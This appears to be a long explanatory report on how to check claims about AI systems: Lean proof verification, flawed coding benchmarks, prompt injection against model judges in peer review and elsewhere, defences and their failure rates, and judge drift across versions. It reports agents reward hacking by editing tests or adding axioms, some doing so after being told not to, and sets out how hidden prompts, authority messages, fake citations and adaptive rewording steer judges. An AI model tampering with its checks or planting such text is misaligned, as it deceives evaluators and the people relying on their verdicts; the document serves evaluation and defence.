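The mathematician Terence Tao helps run a registry of Lean proofs. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists three things a reader needs to establish: that the proof passes Lean's checks, that it contains no cheats such as added axioms, and that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language. Software can check the first two, but the third requires a person who understands both the mathematics and the formal language.

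A valid proof can support the wrong claim. For example, Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If a programmer uses them to define a bank balance as deposits minus withdrawals, it is easy to prove that no account is ever overdrawn. The proof is correct, but only because the definition rules out negative balances. Or suppose a developer proves that every system meeting ten conditions is safe, but two of the conditions contradict each other. The theorem is true, but it doesn't show that any actual system is safe, because no system can meet all ten conditions.

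How much a human needs to check depends on how long the formal statement is and how familiar its definitions are. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the results OpenAI released on October 6 for 372 open problems. One theorem limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch with the intended theorem.

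The release as a whole was harder to check. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

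A Lean proof may also cover only part of what the accompanying papers claim. In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. One counterexample disproves the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof of one. But according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the six papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist. Someone who hears only that the work was "checked in Lean" might think the check covered both claims.

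Checking a proof does not require anyone to understand it. OpenAI's October release included a Lean proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. That lack of understanding would count against a claim that the model can explain its reasoning to mathematicians, but it does not count against the claim that the theorem is true.

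### Tests that reject correct work

Claims about coding ability usually rest on software tests. SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known benchmark, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change. It succeeds if the change passes the tests for the new behaviour and does not break the tests for existing behaviour. Before the benchmark's release in 2024, three software engineers screened each problem for faulty tests and unclear instructions.

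Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution with any other name would fail.
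- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to difficult problems, but it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show further progress.

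Some models passed flawed tests, partly because they had seen the answers. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce an original fix or specific wording from at least some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the audit had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the description did not state, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the software's release notes. The code passed the tests, but this was poor evidence that the model could solve a new problem.

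### Tests that accept wrong work

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered problems that a model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions and unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

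An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 as broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken. Both reviews found overly strict tests, incomplete or misleading instructions, and tests that check too little, so that an unfinished fix can pass. The engineers considered tests that check too little the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents.

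The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of the 80.3% must come from broken tasks. Those passes may include both unfinished fixes and correct solutions that happened to satisfy an unstated requirement, and we can't tell them apart from the score alone.

The leap-year function shows how easily a test suite can miss a fault. The table lists the outputs of one correct program and two faulty ones.

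| Program's rule for a leap year | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Divides by 4 | No | Yes | Yes (wrong) | Yes |
| Divides by 4 but not by 100 | No | Yes | No | No (wrong) |

All three programs pass tests on 2023 and 2024. A test on 1900 catches one fault and a test on 2000 catches the other. Choosing the right years is more reliable than testing many random ones. The program that only checks divisibility by 4 is wrong in three years out of every 400, so a test on 100 random years would miss the fault 47% of the time.

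### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Even a fair and thorough test suite may miss things that matter to the people who will use the code. Four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Five models released in 2024 and 2025 wrote the changes, and the maintainers did not know whether each one came from a person or a model.

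The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68%. To allow for this strictness, the researchers divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 points below the test scores on average, and the unadjusted ones about 35 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

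Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, faults the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to check. The models had only one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, could not respond to comments. Newer models may also do better. The study is therefore weak evidence about what current models can do, but good evidence that a test score should not be used to estimate how much code a project would accept.

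The maintainers also looked at 31 changes, from 27 problems, that had failed the tests, and found a valid change for only one problem. Two things may explain why OpenAI nevertheless found that 59.4% of the audited problems were flawed. OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model kept failing, and a change that fails an unfair test can also have real faults.

### When an agent can reach the check

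Persuasion can't change an oracle's verdict, but an agent may be able to tamper with the oracle. If the agent works on the same computer as the tests, it may edit or remove a test, change the program that reports the result, or write code that only handles the test cases. The score then rises without the software improving. This is reward hacking, and optimising against a model judge raises similar problems.

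Proof checkers have the same weakness. If an agent adds the statement it cannot prove as a new axiom, the checker will accept the proof even though it does not establish the statement. The Next Web reports an experiment in which Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% of the agents cheated after being told not to. That rate does not apply to Lean proofs in general. Lean can list every axiom behind a proof, so a reader who checks the list will find an added one.

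Software tests are harder to protect because each project has its own test files and ways of running them. SWE-bench hides its tests from the model, which makes it harder for the model to write code for those exact cases. Evaluators can also run the tests from a clean copy the agent never had access to. A second set of tests with different inputs would help show whether the code solves the general problem.

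### A narrow claim or a broad one

People who favour oracles may accept all these limits and still argue that a narrow true claim is better than a broad unsupported one. Others can check "passes the tests on 60% of these problems", whereas "writes code that is fit to ship" may mean almost anything. This argument is convincing as advice on how a developer should word its results.

A narrow claim is less useful to the buyer, who wants to know whether the code is fit to ship. Most buyers will read the test score as the answer, and the maintainers' reviews show how wrong they could be. A narrow claim is better only if the developer states its limits as prominently as the score and nobody uses it to make a decision that needs the broad claim.

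Oracles are much better at disproving broad claims than at supporting them. One confirmed leak of patient records would disprove a claim that a system never leaks them, but a thousand tests without a leak would not prove it. If the tests are a random sample of real use, they show at 95% confidence that the system leaks records in no more than about 0.3% of cases, which could still be too many for a hospital.

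Developers can often support a broader claim by adding human review to the oracle. Suppose 60% of a model's changes pass the tests, and maintainers approve 50 of 100 passing changes chosen at random. The developers can then estimate that about 30% of all the changes are acceptable, with a range of roughly 24% to 36% because of the sample size. The 100 reviews produce a figure that a buyer can use, and the part based on tests stays separate from the part based on human opinion.

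### How to audit an oracle

Until evaluators have checked an oracle's errors, they should not assume that it makes fewer than a model judge would. An audit should include these steps:

1. Compare the public claim with the exact condition that the oracle checks. Someone who did not build the oracle should look for cases that meet the condition but not the claim. For a Lean proof, this means reading the formal statement and its definitions.
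2. Run several correct solutions that different people wrote in different ways. If any of them fail, the tests may be too strict. The project's original solution is not enough, because its author may have written the tests to fit it.
3. Run solutions with known faults and count how many the oracle catches. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often judge an oracle by how closely it resembles an existing one, which could reproduce the existing oracle's gaps.
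4. Have experts review random samples of both passes and failures without seeing the verdicts. Reviewing only failures will not reveal tests that accept bad work.
5. Check whether the candidate system could have seen the answers or changed the tests.

Model judges can help by finding suspicious cases. A language model's disagreements exposed the faults in OpenComputer's checking programs, and AI agents investigated the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. But as with disagreement sets, experts also need to check a random sample of the unflagged cases. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the 286 flagged tasks, so they do not show how many of the other 445 are broken.

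## Whether the judged text can steer the judge

Unlike a test suite, a model judge reads code comments, including any that praise the code, and their author may want a high score. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions to the judge in the text it reads.

### Why injection is possible

Evaluators' software sends a judge the rubric, the question and the candidate's answer as one stream of text. The software can label the parts, but the labels are also text. Developers train models to give some parts more authority than others, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) traces prompt injection to models' inability to reliably tell their user's instructions from other text in the same prompt. Developers can't simply train a judge to ignore written instructions, because it needs to follow them to apply a rubric.

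An author can steer a judge with a direct command or with content that only looks like evidence of quality, such as an invented citation. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, treats these as separate kinds of attack because they need different defences. A filter for commands, for example, will not detect a false claim.

How far someone can steer the judge also depends on what they control. A person who submits work can only add text to the judged material. Someone who controls the judge's prompt can change the criteria, for example by telling the judge to overlook missing sources. A developer that grades its own system usually controls both. Even an honest choice of prompt can affect how well the judge resists attack. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 12 models in which changing the prompt template shifted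 resistance by up to 40 percentage points.

### Hidden prompts in scientific papers

The best-documented cases come from peer review. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, where human readers would not see them. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. Some of the prompts asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for the evaluation. The study rejected the defence that the prompts were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules, because the prompts consistently served their authors' interests. A prompt meant as a trap could make the AI leave a recognisable mark in the review without asking it to praise the paper.

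The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest AI conferences, responded that month. ICML's *Publication Ethics* says that hiding a prompt in a paper to seek a favourable review is scientific misconduct, even though ICML had forbidden reviewers to write reviews with language models. It compares the practice to bribing a reviewer who is not supposed to take bribes. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but did not reject them, because the conference was about a week away. Under the stricter rules for 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* makes prompt injection grounds for rejecting all of an author's submissions, whether or not every co-author knew about it.

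The 2025 statement had also said that hidden prompts were acceptable if they only detected AI use, and in 2026 the organisers used some themselves. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers hid an instruction in every paper directing a model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. The instruction did not direct the model to review the paper more or less favourably.

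The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each flagged review. The organisers then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", who review on behalf of a paper they have submitted. The other 108 flagged reviewers did not have this role for any active submission. The first version of the post wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.

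In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. This is strong evidence that models act on text in documents, even when the user has only asked for a review. But it does not show how often planted text would change a verdict, because praising a weak paper conflicts with the request for an honest review and adding a harmless phrase does not. The 795 reviews are also a poor guide to how many reviewers used AI, since a careful reviewer could have removed the instruction or rewritten the review.

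NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer says he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text, but changed his mind after finding hidden prompts in a second paper. Even a harmless instruction can therefore hurt an innocent author if reviewers don't know where it came from.

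Authors still hide prompts in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a biomechanics journal published a paper containing a hidden prompt, and that the publisher has retracted it. Nick Brown, a researcher who looks for such prompts, found one in a figure in a preprint. The journal version did not contain the prompt, so checking only published papers would have missed it.

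### Whether the hidden prompts worked

In *Publish to Perish* (2025), one of the prompts found in preprints had no clear effect, because the model already rated the paper very highly without it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) reports a much larger test, with ten models and 1,000 papers submitted to a 2024 conference. The planted text was an instruction to either praise or criticize the paper. The table shows how often five of the models recommended acceptance.

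| Model | No planted text | Text asking for praise | Text asking for criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Asking for praise raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate by only six points, because the model already accepted nearly everything (human reviewers gave 43% positive ratings). The last column shows that the planted text could still control the model's verdict completely. A lenient judge may therefore seem to resist injection only because its scores have little room to rise.

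More than half of the ratings from Llama and DeepSeek used numbers outside the permitted scale, so their apparent resistance to steering probably reflects trouble following any instructions, including the evaluators'. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Planted messages and newer models

Liu and colleagues tested several generations of models on long documents: scientific papers, CVs, code changes and email threads. Their most effective handwritten attack planted text written to look like a message from someone in authority. The table shows how often each model did what the attacker wanted, averaged over the four tasks. The first column is above zero because a model sometimes approves a paper or a code change even without an attack.

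| Model | Released | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 9% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 8% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | 8% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 9% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 10% | 98% |

The GPT-4o result is now history, but GPT-5.6 was only moderately better. The small Qwen models did not improve at all.

The leading models did much better in a test from November 2026. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) had judges choose between a better and a worse answer, then added a note to the worse one claiming that someone had verified it. The test used 300 pairs from two benchmarks, and every judge was instructed in the prompt to ignore claims about grading. Some judges were ordinary generative models, and others were decision models like JEV, which write no text.

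| Judge | Type | Correct verdicts reversed by the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | Generative | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | Generative | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Generative | 77.3% |
| DReX-Max | Decision | 0.0% |
| JEV | Decision | 23.3% |
| Kev-4B | Decision | 32.2% |
| Mercury-Decide | Decision | 49.0% |

For Kev-4B, a small decision model, the figure ranged from 24% to 33% depending on how Subramanian posed the question. The larger Kev-9B did slightly worse when comparing two answers. Accuracy on ordinary items was also a poor guide to how well a model resisted the note. Mercury-Decide scored 79.7% on JudgeBench and Microsoft's Decision-1 scored 74.6%, but the note reversed 49% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts and only 3.4% of Decision-1's.

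The note often helped the leading generative judges. Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the answer. If the note reversed 2.3% of Haiku's correct verdicts, it must also have corrected about 60% of the wrong ones. But Subramanian added the note only to the worse answer, so a judge that marked down every answer with a note would have scored 100%. Such a judge could be unfair to a good answer that mentions being checked, and a rival could sabotage a competitor's submission by planting a clumsy command in it. To test whether the judges mark down any answer with a note, evaluators would have to add the same note to good answers too.

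Attempts to steer GPT-5.6 succeeded 61% of the time in one study and 2.3% of the time in the other. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues used long documents and a message made to look official, and one of their four tasks was summarising emails rather than judging. Subramanian used shorter texts, gave the judge a better answer for comparison, and warned it about grading claims. An evaluator therefore can't take a model's resistance in one setting as evidence about its resistance in another.

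### Content that looks like evidence

When Subramanian also added fake citations to answers, about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts changed, including those of Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed 58% to 91% of their verdicts. These figures count changes in either direction, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.4% for the planted note. But they are good evidence that judges that resist commands can still be swayed by tone or false authority.

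Tone can also distort safety scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A system could seem safer because it apologises, even if the rest of its answer is just as harmful.

False claims in a text do not always sway the judge. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports that planting comments with the false claim that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. This is likely because the models could inspect the code themselves, whereas a judge without search cannot check whether a citation exists.

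In peer review, an author may be able to raise a language model's score without including anything false. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used an automatic search to reword only the abstracts of 80 rejected papers, about 3.5% of each text. Scores rose significantly for about 38% of the papers. Among those, the average gain on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. A paper was included in the 38% if any of three rewriting styles worked, so chance alone could produce such a rise in up to about 14% of papers. One of the styles exaggerated the paper's contribution, but the most effective was a new abstract based on a summary of the paper.

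Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, changed more of the text but kept all experiments, figures, equations and results fixed. Across three AI reviewers, 75.1% of papers gained at least one point out of ten, with an average gain of 1.21. Emphasising a paper's strengths worked well, while attempts to answer criticism often backfired. The reviewers sometimes treated a weakness as solved when the paper had only discussed it.

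Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. Clear writing is a merit in a paper, good framing may sway human reviewers too, and these edits break no conference rule. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found that soundness scores also rose, although the experiments were the same. A reader who treats the soundness score as a measure of the evidence would be misled, whatever the author intended.

AI reviews can still be good on average. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rated them above reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they tried. Conferences therefore have a good reason to use AI reviews. AAAI, another AI conference, added one to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers for its 2026 meeting. This makes resistance to steering more important, because a judge that is excellent on honest submissions can still fail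 when an author tries to influence it.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most of these tests used a few prepared texts, but a real attacker can try something else if the first attempt fails. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen CVs, five standard attacks succeeded 18% to 29% of the time, but the message posing as an authority succeeded 98% of the time. Evaluators who tried only the standard five would have badly underestimated the risk. Subramanian's low rates for the leading judges come from three fixed texts, so a better text might still succeed.

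Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Suppose each new text has a 2.3% chance of reversing the verdict on a wrong answer. If the attempts were independent, 20 of them would give an attacker a 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%, chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, since a judge that rejects one false claim will probably reject a similar one. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than one who guesses.

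An attack that adapts in this way succeeded up to 73.8% of the time in Maloyan's tests against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from 2025. Keeping the real judge secret gives only partial protection, because an attacker can practise on another model. Attacks developed on one open model worked on another up to 62.6% of the time, and some of the abstracts reworded by Li, Zhang and colleagues also raised scores from reviewers they had not been optimised for. Proprietary models were more resistant than open ones in Maloyan's tests. Evaluators would need to run an adaptive attack on a current leading judge to support a claim about it.

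### How well the defences work

Cleaning a document removes hidden text before the judge sees it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes that funding agencies convert every application to a standard form containing only the text a person can see. The agency would keep a record of anything suspicious so that an auditor could check what it removed. Keuper's results suggest this would stop the tricks found in preprints. Software that extracted the text of a PDF kept the hidden prompts, while software that read an image of each page dropped them.

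Cleaning the judged text can't remove an attack that uses ordinary visible words without also removing legitimate content. In one test in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a judge's false-positive rate under attack was 96% before cleaning and 97% after.

Evaluators can also mark the judged text as data and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* reports that one form of marking cut attack success from over 50% to below 2% in a 2024 study, though an attacker who knows the marking scheme can imitate it. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and found that marking gave almost no benefit in long documents. Their authority message succeeded on 100% of synthetic papers with or without markers. A version of the model specially trained to resist injection also failed on all of them, although it had resisted nearly every attack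 in three benchmarks with short texts. The same defences may work better on a current leading model, but these results show that a defence needs testing on documents as long as the ones it will protect.

A third approach is to detect planted commands. Liu and colleagues tried nine detectors, and most of them either flagged or missed nearly everything. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 20 of which contain planted commands. The table applies to this case the error rates that three of the detectors had on synthetic papers.

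| Detector | Attacks caught, of 20 | Honest papers flagged, of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 20 | 9,980 |
| Attention Tracker | 19 | 4,291 |
| PIShield | 13 | 0 |

PIShield looks the most useful, but the test included only 100 honest papers. It flagged none of them, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean about 300 honest papers wrongly flagged here. It also missed 85% of the attacks in emails. Detectors of this kind look for instructions, so they would probably miss a fake citation or a reworded abstract.

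If a detector can point to the suspect passage, evaluators can grade the submission with and without it. A large difference is a reason to send the case to a person. Liu and colleagues tested part of this idea by removing the passage a tool had located. Attack success fell from 100% to 56% for papers and to 32% for CVs, so the tool often failed to remove all of the attack. A difference between the two verdicts also doesn't prove an attack, because removing a genuine result should change the score too, and some judges change their verdicts between identical runs. Evaluators would need to grade both versions several times and have an expert decide whether the passage deserved its effect.

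Adding judges can help if they have different weaknesses. In Maloyan's tests, a committee of seven different models reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 73.8% to 19.3%. But the 73.8% was for the most vulnerable model, so replacing that model with one stronger judge might have helped as much.

The most reliable defence against persuasive prose is a check that never reads it, such as a proof checker or a program that inspects saved files. Evaluators can apply the same idea to a model judge by limiting what it reads. Microsoft's medical judge needed only the final diagnosis, which leaves an author much less room for persuasion. Limiting the input does not work when evaluators want to judge the prose itself, as with an essay, medical advice or a possibly harmful answer.

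### Claims that give an author a motive

Injection matters most when somebody who gains from a good verdict can write text that the judge will read.

| Claim | Who can write text the judge reads | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|
| This paper should be published | The authors | Publication |
| This project deserves a grant | The applicant | Funding |
| This person is qualified for the job | The applicant | An interview |
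| This code is safe to merge | The programmer | A harmful or careless change goes through |
| This legal filing is sound | One side in the case | A more favourable summary for the court |
| This AI agent behaved safely | Anyone whose web pages or emails the agent read | Their interference goes unnoticed |
| This product is better than its rivals | The company that configures the product | Sales |

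Hidden prompts have already appeared outside science. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that a person suing without a lawyer had put them in court filings and added more after being caught.

When an engineer compares two drafts of a private prompt, nobody is trying to manipulate the judge. That risk appears if a company publishes the same comparison to win customers, because the company can instruct its product to write in a style the judge scores highly. A candidate system may also learn during training to give empty or formulaic answers that score well, without anyone intending it.

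If the company also wrote the judge's prompt, cleaning the product's answers does not correct any bias in the criteria. Buyers then need an independent evaluator to choose the prompt, or at least to inspect it. Publishing the prompt would let outsiders check it but would also help applicants and vendors tailor their text to the judge. Bicakci suggests a compromise for grants: secure hardware signs a record of which model, prompt and rubric processed each application. An auditor could then confirm that the agency used the approved versions without revealing them to applicants. The record would not show that the criteria were fair or that the judge resisted manipulation.

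For any claim in the table, the evaluator should take wrong answers that the judge normally rejects, add both commands and misleading content to them, and let the attacker make several attempts. The evaluator should report the false-positive rate under the most successful attack, because an average that includes weak attacks would hide the one a motivated author would use.

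## Whether a judge keeps the same standard over time

A judge's scores can shift even when nobody is trying to influence the judge. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic tool scores 80 out of 100 in March and 76 in September. The tool may have got worse, or the judge may have become stricter. The hospital needs to know which before deciding whether to withdraw the tool.

### Four changes that look alike

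At least four kinds of change could explain the fall:

- The candidate system changed, or it received harder cases.
- The judge model changed, because the evaluators or their provider moved to a new version.
- The judge's prompt changed, or the software and hardware that run the model did.
- The people who write the criteria changed their minds about what counts as a good answer.

If the evaluators kept the March answers, they can have the judge score them again in September. If the score is still about 80, the judge has probably not changed. If it has moved by more than the usual noise between runs, the judge has changed. To find out what changed, the evaluators need a record of the model version, prompt and rubric they used on each date.

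For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine professionals grade the output of a model that picked out names, such as brands, from tweets. Two of them at first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entries were proper nouns, so the same output could fail early in the session and pass later.

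If evaluators compare a judge with people's labels, a change in how those people rate can look like a change in the judge. To correct for this, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate some of the same ideas in two rounds, then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from their second-round ratings of new ones.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

The model an evaluator uses as a judge can change even when the evaluator requests it by the same name every day. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the team looked for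 large, lasting shifts.

The team found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The weights are fixed once published, but each provider chooses the software and hardware that run them and may compress the model to save money. The team detected none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

No provider confirmed what had changed, and a shift in these probabilities may not change a judge's verdicts. But monitoring an endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, so it is a cheap way to decide when to test the judge thoroughly. It works only on endpoints that reveal the probabilities, which 23% of those that responded on OpenRouter did.

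In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge's verdicts clearly changed within a day. When it labelled the same 150 answers again, 24 of the 75 it had first labelled "endorse" got a different label, and no answer changed to "endorse". Random noise would probably have moved some answers in both directions. The team locked the version of the software it used to access Gemini and made Claude, whose labels had been stable, its main judge.

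### How far a new version can move the scores

In August 2026, Sunkavalli tested whether evaluators might overlook a version change (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026). Before collecting data, Sunkavalli registered a prediction of "silent drift", in which a new version becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with human graders stays the same. Twelve judges then scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1000. The table compares five older models with their successors. Weighted kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

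| Version change | Change in average score | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five shifts in the average were too large to be chance, but they went in different directions. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, so the prediction of silent drift, in which the average shifts but agreement does not, was wrong.

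Although agreement fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6, its scores correlated slightly better with the human scores than those of Sonnet 4.5 did (0.53 compared with 0.51), so the fall does not show that it was worse at telling good essays from bad ones. But its scores were much lower than Sonnet 4.5's, and a school that switched versions between two year groups would have seen a 133-point decline even if the students wrote equally well.

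More recent models show even larger shifts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, an AI conference, before the conference had announced any decisions. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 62% and Claude Opus 5.5 only 10%. The newer version changed 95 verdicts from accept to reject and none from reject to accept. On 60 papers, the share favoured for acceptance fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In a sample of up to 24 papers, running the same version twice changed at most five verdicts.

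Changing the prompt did not remove the difference. When Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of the smaller sample and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%. Changing the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the task) lowered the share Opus 4.6 favoured accepting from 82% to 57% but left every Opus 5.5 rating unchanged. An evaluator who tested only Opus 5.5 might wrongly conclude that the system prompt doesn't matter.

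The newer version may have been harsher partly because it found more faults. When Guo had the critiques rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. This suggests that the extra criticisms were mostly real, although the check relies on another model. The same paper can therefore score lower because the judge has improved.

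### Newer judges are not always stricter or better

In October 2026, Zhang and Yang's *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested whether every new judge is harsher, as these results might suggest, using three pairs of open-weight models. The study used 14,882 judge calls, including some from later tests of commercial models. The judges scored research proposals based on conference submissions. Zhang and Yang also compared which proposals each version placed in its top 30%, as a funding agency might.

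| Version change | Shift in average, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Extra change compared with rerunning one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The judges did not generally become harsher. The most serious problems also did not show up in the averages. Gemma's average barely changed because the new version was much stricter on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. These shifts also changed which proposals ranked highest.

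The new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its top 30% consisted mostly of ties. Its average score alone would suggest only that it was a somewhat more lenient judge. Between the old version and the new one, 59% of the selection changed, compared with about 70% if the new selection had been made at random. The old version was already inconsistent between two runs, which accounts for most of the 59%.

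The new Mistral version still wrote specific comments on each proposal and could list the proposal's defects, so someone reading the comments might not have noticed that the scores had become useless. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the same model didn't have this problem when judging code. Evaluators therefore need to test a new version on their own task with their own prompt.

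Newer or larger judges are often no more accurate. In July 2026 Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive MiniMax releases on three sets of paired answers, comparing each model with the next larger or newer one. Only two of the 18 comparisons showed a reliable gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next smallest. Accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points between successive MiniMax releases. The tests may have missed small gains, but they don't support assuming that an upgrade helps.

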